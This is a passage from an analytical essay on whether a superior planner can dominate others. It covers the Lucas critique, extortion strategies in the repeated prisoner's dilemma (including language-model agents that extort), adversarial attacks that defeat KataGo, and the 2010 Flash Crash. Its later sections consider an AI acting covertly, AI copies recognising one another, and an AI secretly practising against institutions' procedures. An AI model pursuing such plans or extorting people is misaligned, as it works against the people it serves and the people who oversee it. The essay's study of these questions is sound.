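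Formal tests also found no significant shift in the backward-looking equations at the known dates of changes at the Federal Reserve, while both forward-looking models failed. When Estrella and Fuhrer let the data pick the date of the break, every model showed some instability, though the evidence against the backward-looking one was much weaker. In the published version, *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models* (2003), they again concluded that some forward-looking models may be less stable than backward-looking ones. Evidently, a model can assume that people optimize and still describe them incorrectly. The blog post *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) makes the related complaint that such models are subject to the critique if economists estimate them when the economy is closer to equilibrium than in the period they want to forecast.

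An equation can also pass these tests when people do look ahead. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, simulated economies built so that Lucas was right. People looked ahead to varying degrees, and halfway through each run the central bank switched between rules estimated from the Federal Reserve's earlier and later behaviour. Rudebusch then fitted a backward-looking model to 60 years of simulated data and tested whether its equations had changed. The test would give a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time, and it detected the real change in only about 6 per cent of samples in the median case and 15.8 per cent at most. When he roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, the maximum rose to 45 per cent. The shifts in the equations were also too small to make much economic difference. The published version (2005) reconciles Lucas's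 theory with the apparent stability of backward-looking models in the same way.

Both studies used backward-looking inflation equations in which the weights on past inflation add up to almost exactly one. Holding output above its normal level therefore makes inflation keep climbing, much as in the example with adaptive expectations, so these models already lacked the permanent trade-off of the original Phillips curve that Lucas attacked. Rudebusch also left out changes in the equations' constant terms, such as those that might follow from a lower inflation target, although he called such changes an "obvious" effect of the critique. The shift in the example above, from 6 to 7, was entirely in the constant term.

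Rudebusch made another choice that probably favoured stability. Some estimates suggest that before 1979 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by only about 0.8 percentage points for each extra point of inflation, but he used a stronger response to keep his simulated economy stable. Under the weaker response, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms for people who expect more inflation, so they spend more, and prices may rise because people expected them to. Surico and Lubik (2010), in *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, allowed for such self-fulfilling expectations in a model calibrated to the Federal Reserve's change of policy. They found that the change did alter both the coefficients of a backward-looking model and the variance of its errors. Self-fulfilling inflation is also an emergent outcome, although it requires people who look ahead.

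How much the critique matters in practice therefore depends on how far the new policy departs from past experience. A modest change may leave an old equation usable, but Rudebusch himself warned against relying on one for policies outside past experience. It also depends on how forward-looking people are, and estimates of this vary widely. Rudebusch thought the weight of expected future inflation in determining current inflation could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, with past inflation accounting for the rest.

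### Agents who differ and learn

Complexity economists, who model agents that differ from one another and learn, reply that perfect foresight is a poor description of people too. Doyne Farmer, the best-known advocate of this view, argues in *Making Sense of Chaos* (2024) that economists should simulate the economy from the bottom up. A researcher interviewed by Lux Capital said that the agents in such models, if they reason at all, reason "a few steps ahead, not an infinite number of steps ahead".

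The result in the example changes if people form expectations in different ways. If half the public expects last year's inflation to continue and half foresees the policy, average expected inflation is 3 per cent, so raising inflation from 2 to 4 per cent cuts unemployment to 4.5 per cent. Later results depend on how the first half learns. They may copy the people who forecast well, or raise their forecasts a little after each mistake. Similar questions arise in financial markets, where traders use competing methods of prediction.

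Farmer (2025), in *Quantitative agent-based models*, accepts that agent-based modellers have to answer Lucas's critique, and thinks that learning is the best answer. An agent that follows the rule "imitate the best" will change its behaviour when a new policy makes a different behaviour successful, even though the rule stays the same. Dropping the requirement that agents find the best possible plan also leaves room for more detail. Sethi (2010) quotes a complaint that the Federal Reserve's equilibrium models left out banks and derivatives because they made the mathematics too hard. Farmer reports that one detailed agent-based model now predicts the economy about as accurately as mainstream models. This is encouraging, but Lucas argued that a model can forecast well while policy stays the same and still be useless for judging a new policy.

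Farmer's model of the 2008 financial crisis has the opposite weakness to models with perfect foresight, because its investors don't anticipate the crash. A bank in the model bases its borrowing on the market's average volatility over the past two years. While markets are calm, it borrows more and buys more shares, which pushes prices up and makes the market fragile, until prices crash. The cycle takes about ten years and continues even without outside shocks. A Lucas-style critic would ask why no investor notices the pattern and sells before the crash, and what would happen to the cycle if many did. *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, Axtell and Farmer's survey of the field, mostly presents such models as a complement to conventional ones.

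### One planner and a whole public

In Lucas's case a whole public anticipates one policymaker, whereas the argument about AI usually concerns one planner among many agents. If only one person in a hundred foresees the rise in inflation and the rest expect last year's rate, average expected inflation is 2.02 per cent and unemployment falls to 4.01 per cent, almost exactly as the old Phillips curve predicts. Like the blockbusting speculators, the few who saw the policy coming may profit from the old regularity, for instance by borrowing at a fixed rate beforehand, but they don't break it. They also aren't quite planners, since each can predict inflation while ignoring their own negligible effect on it.

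A powerful AI would be more like the government, which affects the whole economy and has to allow for how people will respond. In the example, the government found and exploited a regularity, then lost its advantage as the public caught on. But Lucas's public was well placed to learn, because prices are visible in every shop and the same kind of policy continues for years. People would have far less to learn from if an AI acted covertly or only once.

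## Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a planner can gain an advantage because its opponent learns, whereas the government in the Phillips-curve example lost its advantage as the public learned. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows how a player who understands the game can take most of the gains when the opponent simply adjusts his play to raise his own score.

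In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns more points in any single round, whatever the other player does, but over many rounds each player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated game. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Many people concluded that fair, cooperative strategies do best in the long run and that evolution tends to produce them.

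William Press, a computational scientist, found the exception by accident. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), a discussion on the website Edge, he recalled that his program for finding stable pairs of strategies kept crashing. The program assumed that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score, but against certain opponents it doesn't. Press showed this to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who sent back the general mathematics a day later.

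### How one player can tie the two scores together

Press and Dyson studied memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. In a two-player match against a memory-one strategy, an opponent gains nothing from having a longer memory.

A player's surplus is their payoff minus 1, the payoff each player gets when both defect. Suppose an extortioner wants her average surplus to be three times her opponent's. After each round, she subtracts three times his surplus in that round from her own and divides the result by 26. If she cooperated in that round, she adds 1. The result is her probability of cooperating in the next round.

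| Last round | Points (hers, his) | Her surplus minus three times his | Probability that she cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only she cooperated | 0, 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only he cooperated | 5, 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Over a long game, the number of times she switches from defecting to cooperating can differ by at most one from the number of times she switches back, so her adjustments up and down average to zero. Each adjustment is one twenty-sixth of the number in the third column, so that number must also average zero, and her average surplus is therefore three times his, however he plays. Press and Dyson derived the same result by setting a determinant to zero, so they called these strategies zero-determinant strategies. Any divisor of 13 or more would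 also work, and a larger one makes her change her move less often.

If the opponent always cooperates, only the first and third rows of the table can occur. The share of rounds in which she cooperates, c, then satisfies

c = (11/13) · c + (7/26) · (1 − c)

so c is 7/11. She earns 3 points in 7/11 of the rounds and 5 in the rest, or about 3.73 on average. He earns 3 points in 7/11 of the rounds and nothing in the rest, or about 1.91. An opponent who tosses a coin gets about 1.52 while she gets 2.56, and one who always defects leaves them both with 1. A player who cares only about his own score therefore does best by cooperating every time, and each extra point he earns gives her three.

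Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner playing against an opponent who makes small changes to his strategy whenever they raise his score. The extortion factor, the ratio of her surplus to his, was 5. In every run he ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 points a round to her 3.94. Press and Dyson didn't prove that this always happens, but they tried many more runs than they published and found no exception.

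The extortioner fixes a linear relation between the two scores, but her opponent's behaviour determines where on that line they end up, so she still doesn't choose her own score. If she demands more, her best possible score rises towards 4.33, while his falls towards 1, where he no longer has a reason to cooperate. Another kind of zero-determinant strategy lets her set his score to any value from 1 to 3, but then her own score depends on what he does.

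She also does all her planning before the game. Once she has chosen the four probabilities, she can "go to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it. A rule-follower with the same probabilities would earn just as much. Her advantage comes from correctly predicting how her opponent will learn and from not changing her strategy in response.

### Opponents who refuse

Press and Dyson themselves described the main limit on extortion. An opponent with a theory of mind, who realizes that the extortioner has a strategy and could change it, may refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms. The game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both worse off. With an extortion factor of 3, if the opponent refuses completely, the opponent loses 0.91 points a round and the extortioner loses 2.73. The larger the factor, the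 more the extortioner loses relative to the opponent.

Refusing to give in to an extortioner works only if she notices and can still change her strategy. If she has fixed her strategy and stopped watching, her opponent only loses points by refusing. She therefore benefits from being unable to withdraw her threat, whereas the government in the Phillips-curve example did badly because nobody believed it would keep its promise.

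An opponent doesn't need a theory of mind to resist the extortioner. Tit for tat guarantees both players the same average score in a long game. Since her surplus must be three times his, the scores can be equal only if both surpluses are zero, so each player gets 1. Tit for tat, one of the simplest rules in the literature, therefore denies her any gain but earns nothing extra itself, while a more flexible learner gives in to the extortion.

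Two extortioners also end up with 1 point each, because each surplus can be three times the other only if both are zero. But players who understand zero-determinant strategies can instead agree to set each other's score to 3, which Press described as a treaty. Neither can gain by cheating, because neither controls their own score, and each can punish the other by lowering the other's score for a while. So two planners may get the worst or the best joint outcome, depending on whether they reach an agreement.

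### Extortion in evolving populations

Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, two pioneers of evolutionary game theory, objected to the phrase "evolutionary opponent" in the Edge discussion. They pointed out that the opponent in Press and Dyson's paper adapts rather than evolves, since only populations evolve. In a population, successful strategies become more common, so an extortioner who does well will increasingly meet other extortioners.

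Adami and Hintze (2012) showed in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that extortion is not evolutionarily stable. In a large population of extortioners with an extortion factor of 3, nearly everyone earns 1 point a round. A newcomer who always cooperates earns 1.91, so cooperators spread. If these were the only two strategies, cooperators would not drive out the extortioners, and the population would settle at five cooperators for every four extortioners, because extortioners earn more than cooperators once there are enough cooperators to exploit.

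Other rivals can eliminate a zero-determinant strategy. Adami and Hintze simulated 1,024 agents, some of whom used a zero-determinant strategy that holds every opponent to 2 points a round. The rest played Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. The zero-determinant players won every match against Pavlov, by about 2.45 to 2. But Pavlov players earn 3 from one another, while zero-determinant players hold each other to 2. Pavlov took over whether the zero-determinant players started as 40 or 60 per cent of the population. In other simulations, every agent began with the zero-determinant strategy, and its probabilities of cooperating could mutate. Over about 500 generations, the population evolved into generous cooperators.

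The strategy does better if its users can recognize each other. Adami and Hintze gave them a tag, so that they cooperated among themselves and held only outsiders to 2 points. Against players who always defect, they then needed to make up just over 20 per cent of the population to win. When rivals could also read the tags and cooperated only with their own kind, they needed about 69 per cent. Rivals might also fake the tag, and Adami and Hintze expected any advantage from recognition to be short-lived, but copies of a single AI system might recognize one another more easily than most agents can.

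Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that evolution favours generous strategies. A generous player gets the full reward when both cooperate, but loses more than her opponent when cooperation breaks down. In their simulations, a player who cooperated lost 1 point and the other player gained 3, and players tended to copy those who did better. The researchers started 1,000 populations of 100 players each with extortionate strategies, and on average the populations evolved towards generosity.

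The successful strategies were only moderately generous. A generous zero-determinant strategy resists replacement in a population of N players under weak selection if its user loses at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1) times as much as the opponent when cooperation fails. For 100 players, this limit is about 1.97. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed any memory-one strategy to appear, populations spent more than 100 times as long near these robust strategies as expected by chance.

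Very small populations were the exception. Defectors tended to dominate them in Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, which ranged from 2 to 1,000 players. With only two players, one gets ahead by beating the other. In a larger population, most of a player's score comes from matches against others, so an extortioner who wins each match narrowly at a low score falls behind players who cooperate with one another.

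These results are about strategies that spread by reproduction or imitation. A lone extortioner might still succeed, since she might never meet another extortioner or face pressure to change. But the results are evidence against treating a strategy as generally superior because it wins every match. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well in every setting.

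### How people respond

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, two extortionate and two generous. Nobody told the students how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they had. The payoffs were the usual ones, with each point worth ten cents. The more extortionate program enforced an extortion factor of 3, using the strategy in the table with 13 as the divisor.

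The stronger extortioner would have earned about 37 cents a round from someone who always cooperated, but it earned only 19.2. The milder extortioner earned 20.8 cents, and the two generous programs earned 23.5 and 23.7. Both extortioners earned more than the people they played, as they must in theory, but less than the generous programs. People facing the stronger extortioner averaged €7.65 from the game, compared with €16.78 for those facing the most generous program.

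The students cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds against extortion and 67.7 per cent against generosity, although the financial incentives to cooperate were similar. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortioner never cooperated. Against the stronger extortioner, each ten-point drop in a student's percentage of cooperation cost the program 2.9 cents a round and the student 1.1 cents. Hilbe and colleagues thought resentment of unfairness was a more likely explanation than a lack of time to learn that cooperation paid, because students did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated. Over half the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions.

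A later experiment, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, reached the opposite result under different conditions. When people played for long enough and knew their opponent was a computer, they eventually cooperated about as much with extortioners as with generous programs. Extortion then earned more, and over half of the extortioners ended with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. There is little point in punishing a program that can't relent, as a person might. People's willingness to refuse may therefore be weaker protection against an AI than against another person, at least if they believe the AI won't change its terms.

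### Language models and other trained agents

Experiments with AI systems have tested strategies that aren't limited to four fixed probabilities. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to play a version of the game with slightly different payoffs. When two copies each learned to maximize their own score, they ended up defecting and got 1 point a round. The researchers also made one copy a "shaper", which received a running count of past outcomes and updated its strategy only after five games of 20 rounds, while its opponent updated after every game. The shaper ended up earning 3.96 points a round and the opponent 0.10.

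This is more than any zero-determinant extortioner could get. It also means the opponent had learned badly, since it could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point a round by always defecting. The shaper cooperated often at first and then gradually stopped, but the opponent kept cooperating. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, and a more capable learner might well have resisted.

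In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when extortioners keep learning. They first trained a small neural network against many simple strategies, until it could work out an opponent's behaviour during a game and respond well. This ability made it exploitable, and a second network trained against it learned to extort it. When they trained two of these extortioners against each other, each one's attempts to exploit the other pushed both towards cooperation. Two extortioners with fixed strategies would have stayed at mutual defection. The cooperation was emergent, because each network was trained only to raise its own score.

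Whether the agents learned to cooperate depended on how they trained. In the main experiment, agents that met a mixture of simple strategies and other learners learned to cooperate. Those that trained only against another learner learned to defect, as did those that received information about their opponent at the start of each game. The agents were open to influence because they had to adapt to their opponent during play, and identifying the opponent in advance removed that need.

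Language models may find it hard to recognize an opponent's strategy. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters played 50 games against each of five fixed strategies. It usually identified an opponent that always cooperated, and exploited it by defecting. Against tit for tat, it finished almost half the rounds with a wrong belief about its opponent. In 94.6 per cent of those rounds, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit for tat for a player who always defects. The experiment didn't include extortion, but an extortioner's partly random play should be harder to identify than tit for tat, so a model like this would probably struggle to recognize that it was facing an ultimatum. Larger models may do much better.

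### When the advantage lasts

The opponent must learn quickly enough to discover that cooperation increases its payoff, but be slow to understand or resist the arrangement. Hilbe and colleagues note that in theory extortioners must either keep their strategy fixed or change it more slowly than their opponents do. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave their shaper this advantage by having it update less often. Opponents can exploit a fixed strategy that has a hidden weakness, as happened with superhuman Go programs, but no opponent can outscore an extortioner in a long two-player match.

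Extortion is also easier against few opponents. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* extends the mathematics to groups whose members decide whether to contribute to a common pot. The larger the group, the harder it is for one member to enforce a high extortion factor over the others combined. But delegation can reduce the number of players. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, people divided into subgroups tended to elect representatives who got the other subgroups to contribute while contributing less themselves.

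In Press and Dyson's game, the extortioner's opponent can't leave. If he could find a partner who reliably cooperated, he would earn 3 points a round instead of 1.91, and the extortioner would have to offer better terms or lose him. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that people attempted extortion when they played each other, but succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium, so that the exploited player had no better response. In other games cooperation broke down.

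The extortioner's position is even stronger if she can leave and her opponent can't. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one member of each group could replace another. Of the 29 people with this power, 13 became extortioners. They earned an average of 27.1 cents a round, and their partners earned 16.1. The other 16 people with this power earned 22.1.

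## Superhuman Go programs and the opponents trained to beat them

An extortioner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma profits from keeping her strategy fixed while her opponent learns, but a fixed strategy made the best Go programs vulnerable. Researchers trained an opponent against an unchanging copy of a program that plays far better than any human. The trained opponent lost to amateurs but beat the program almost every time.

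In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How KataGo plans

The programmer David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and it became the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Its neural network makes two estimates about a position: a probability for each possible next move, and the chance of winning. A tree search then explores possible continuations, adding roughly one position per "visit". At each of its own turns in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

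V + α · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here V is the average estimated chance of winning after the move, and P is the probability the network gives the move. N is the number of continuations the search has explored from this position, n is the number of those that began with this move, and the constant α sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. The network guides the search as well as scoring the positions it reaches. With α at 1 and 10,000 continuations explored, a move whose P is 0.0001 gets a bonus of only 0.01 even if the search has never tried it. The search may therefore never explore a move that would save the game if the network gives it a very low probability.

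KataGo learns by playing against itself, and its search uses the same network to predict the opponent's replies. The search looks many moves ahead, but it always models the opponent as a player much like KataGo.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence that KataGo is superhuman at ordinary play. An earlier program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo beat ELF OpenGo early in its development and has since trained for about 30 times as long. Before a match against KataGo in July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*).

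Superhuman play can still be far from perfect. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) defines perfect play as choosing an optimal move in every legal position. Researchers can check programs against that standard in games that computers have solved, such as Connect Four. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so they cannot check KataGo this way and can find its mistakes only through play.

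### An opponent trained against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues looked for such mistakes by training a second program, the adversary, to play against KataGo, which was not itself trained on these games. The adversary could make only the moves open to any player, placing a stone or passing, but it could query KataGo's network about any position. In its tree search, it used KataGo's network instead of its own to choose KataGo's moves. An untrained adversary would have lost every game, so it began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

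When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won 99.9 per cent of their games by luring it into passing too early, which let the game end. Training the adversary took only 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a retest. But this rule forced KataGo to make a losing move in positions where the best move was to pass, and another adversary learned to set up these positions.

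The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and got a much stronger attack, which also worked without the patch. The new adversary won all 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo playing without search, and 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move, which is more than enough to surpass the best humans. More search helped KataGo, but slowly. In smaller tests of 50 games each, the adversary won 82 per cent against a million visits and 72 per cent against ten million. That much search would take over an hour a move on good home hardware. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes positions in which KataGo missed the right move even after a billion visits.

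The adversary used only 600 visits a move, and giving it more did not help. Its advantage came from having a model of how KataGo would respond. KataGo had no such model of the adversary, so in that respect the adversary was the better planner.

### The weakness and its cause

The adversary builds a group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's stones. KataGo's group now forms a closed ring, and the network badly overestimates its safety. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

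Wu offered an explanation in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later research. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so the network gets little practice with them, and what it learns from ordinary fights carries over poorly. Rings also vary in size, interior space and the state of the neighbouring groups, so there are a vast number of cases to learn. The blind spot is thus an unintended product of feedback, since KataGo's style of play determines the games it learns from, and those games reinforce the style. The concept of emergence helps to explain the blind spot even though KataGo plans.

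One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

Go ratings depend on the pattern that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. Wang and colleagues note that earlier research suggested this pattern holds better as players improve. Yet KataGo can beat professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. Ratings still predict most games well, but they fail when an opponent chooses its moves for their effect on one particular player, as we would expect from the weak version of the argument from planning.

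### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, Wu and his collaborators started 0.08 per cent of KataGo's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved networks, and it won 47 per cent of games against one of them at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence at greater length and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points more directly. Wu had suspected that the older design caused the vulnerability. The new program was weaker than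 KataGo but reached the level of top human players when it searched deeply.

| Defence | Newly trained attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on more positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
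| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't retake because of a rule against repeating an earlier position. Wu thought the network had learned to ignore this rule because it almost never matters.

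None of the defences stopped every new attacker, but they made some attacks harder. For example, the separately trained attacker in the table rarely won once KataGo searched eight times as much. Blocking known attacks also took much less computing than creating them: over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. But KataGo had to cope with every kind of ring, because an attacker could exploit any one it still misjudged.

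Since these tests, KataGo has gained transformer networks of its own, introduced in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that they make fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but AI Sensei sells analysis based on KataGo, and its claim concerns ordinary play. No one seems to have published a test of the new networks against freshly trained attackers. The results with the vision transformer give little reason to think that a new architecture would be enough to stop such attacks.

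### How much access the attackers needed

The ring adversary trained on about a million games and used 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's own training. An earlier version, trained with about half that computing, already won 94 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. However, no human opponent could play a million games, and few real adversaries would keep playing the same way while an opponent trained against them for that long.

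Repeated play alone doesn't seem to be enough to find such a weakness. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years before the attack, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar case in an online war game where players see only part of the map. A program that learned by self-play topped all ten weekly standings during its deployment, in a field of thousands of players, although the best human won 67 of 256 games against it. Besides many games, the Go researchers had a copy of KataGo that they could query about any position and a method for automatically searching for its mistakes.

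Once someone has found a weakness, others need much less access to exploit it. The human expert never queried the network of the bot he beat, and people have since used ring attacks against several other top programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt. The adversary transferred poorly, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, because it kept predicting KataGo's replies. People could adapt the attack because they understood the general idea. The shared weakness also counts against relying on diversity among programs for safety, since separate teams built these and the same attack beat all of them.

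### If the planner learns, hides its strategy or needs to win only once

In these experiments, KataGo learned between rounds, but each attacker trained against a version that had stopped learning. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defender that keeps learning while an attacker trains against it, so that every practice game gives the defender a chance to notice the attack. This might help a great deal, although a program that learns from its opponents also gives them a way to influence it. Further training also does not always repair a weakness. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removed selected moves from game-playing programs' options, mostly in simplified poker, and the programs did not recover with longer training. No Go player can remove an opponent's moves this way, so the result is only suggestive.

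Hiding a strategy makes it harder to study. Suppose a program playing rock-paper-scissors chooses rock 40 per cent of the time and the other two 30 per cent each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40 per cent of games and loses 30 per cent. But an opponent who sees only the program's moves would need about 200 games to distinguish the bias clearly from chance, and if the program changed its bias every 50 games, the opponent might never learn the current one in time. An opponent with a copy of the program could measure the bias before the first game.

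*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines exploitability as what a best-responding adversary wins beyond the value of the game to that adversary. In a two-player zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero, so it doesn't need to stay secret. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time, which also gives up any profit from an opponent who always plays rock. Even an unexploitable strategy can lose a single game. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro, a superhuman program for a form of chess with hidden pieces. Obscuro aims for equilibrium play, which involves some randomness, and a beginner who plays the right opening moves has a small chance of beating it almost at once.

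Whether such a loss matters depends on which side needs only one win. At 4,096 visits, the separately trained attacker in the table won 4 per cent of games, so a planner facing it would win a single decisive game 96 per cent of the time. But if one defeat would ruin the planner, the attacker has about an even chance of winning at least once in 17 games (1 − 0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.5).

Shin's match against KataGo shows how playing more than one game lets a person adapt. Shin started with two extra stones, worth about 18 points, and had five hours for each game. KataGo was limited to 20 seconds a move, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. In the first game, which Shin lost, KataGo's second move surprised him, and he said it made his month of preparation useless. In the second, he steered the game into a known sequence of more than 50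 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won that game and the next, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), apparently by ordinary good play and without a ring attack. He still doubted that he could beat KataGo consistently with the same handicap.

### From Go to less orderly settings

The Go results are strong evidence against assuming that a superior planner has no weaknesses an opponent can exploit. Go should favour the defender, as Tseng and colleagues point out, because the attacker has few options each turn and the program trains specifically to defeat opponents. KataGo was far above human level, so general incompetence does not explain its weakness. Premise 5 of the argument from planning, that a capable planner's aims and abilities determine the outcome, fails here once a weaker player knows where the planner errs.

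A defender of premise 5 can reply that the attackers had conditions no real opponent of an AI could count on. Go has fixed rules, losing did the attackers no harm, and they could start again whenever they liked. An AI pursuing a harmful plan might act only once and give its opponents no such practice. This reply is convincing for a single surprise move, but weaker for an AI that must operate for months among people who can study it, or whose developers keep a copy to test beforehand. The real world also allows many more kinds of move than Go, which probably means more gaps to find and more ways to hide them.

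The same asymmetry could work in an AI's favour. Many human institutions follow published procedures that change slowly, and much of the software they depend on can be freely copied. An AI could practise against these procedures and software, much as the adversary did against KataGo, without the knowledge of the people responsible for them.

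## Financial markets: the 2010 Flash Crash and the decay of trading advantages

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 or 6 per cent in less than five minutes and regained most of the loss within half an hour, without any news that could explain either move. In one account of this "Flash Crash", ordinary trading programs reacted to one another and nobody wanted the result. In another, a London trader who had spent hours that day deceiving those programs was partly to blame. Markets are also a good place to see how long a planner's advantage lasts, because many rivals have a strong incentive to copy it or trade against it.

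### The fall and the recovery

The first account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and was then worth about $55,000.

| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund company's program starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
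| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have just bought, and the price falls 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders trade over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but buy only about 200 net, and the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to rise |
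| 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to its level before the fall |

The fund company, Waddell & Reed, wanted to protect its shareholdings against further losses when investors were already worried about Greek debt. Its program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. But volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, although no new buyer has appeared. The program sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. The company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the same number, using methods that took account of price and time.

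The size of the sale can't be the whole explanation. The program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and the other 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, while prices were rising. The number of willing buyers had changed far more than the rate of selling. Standing buy orders for the E-mini fell from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 and about $58 million just before the pause. Waddell & Reed said in its defence that its trades were only 1 per cent of the day's volume and that the market normally absorbs such trades easily (FOW, *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*). This is compatible with the regulators' account, because 6 May was not a normal day.

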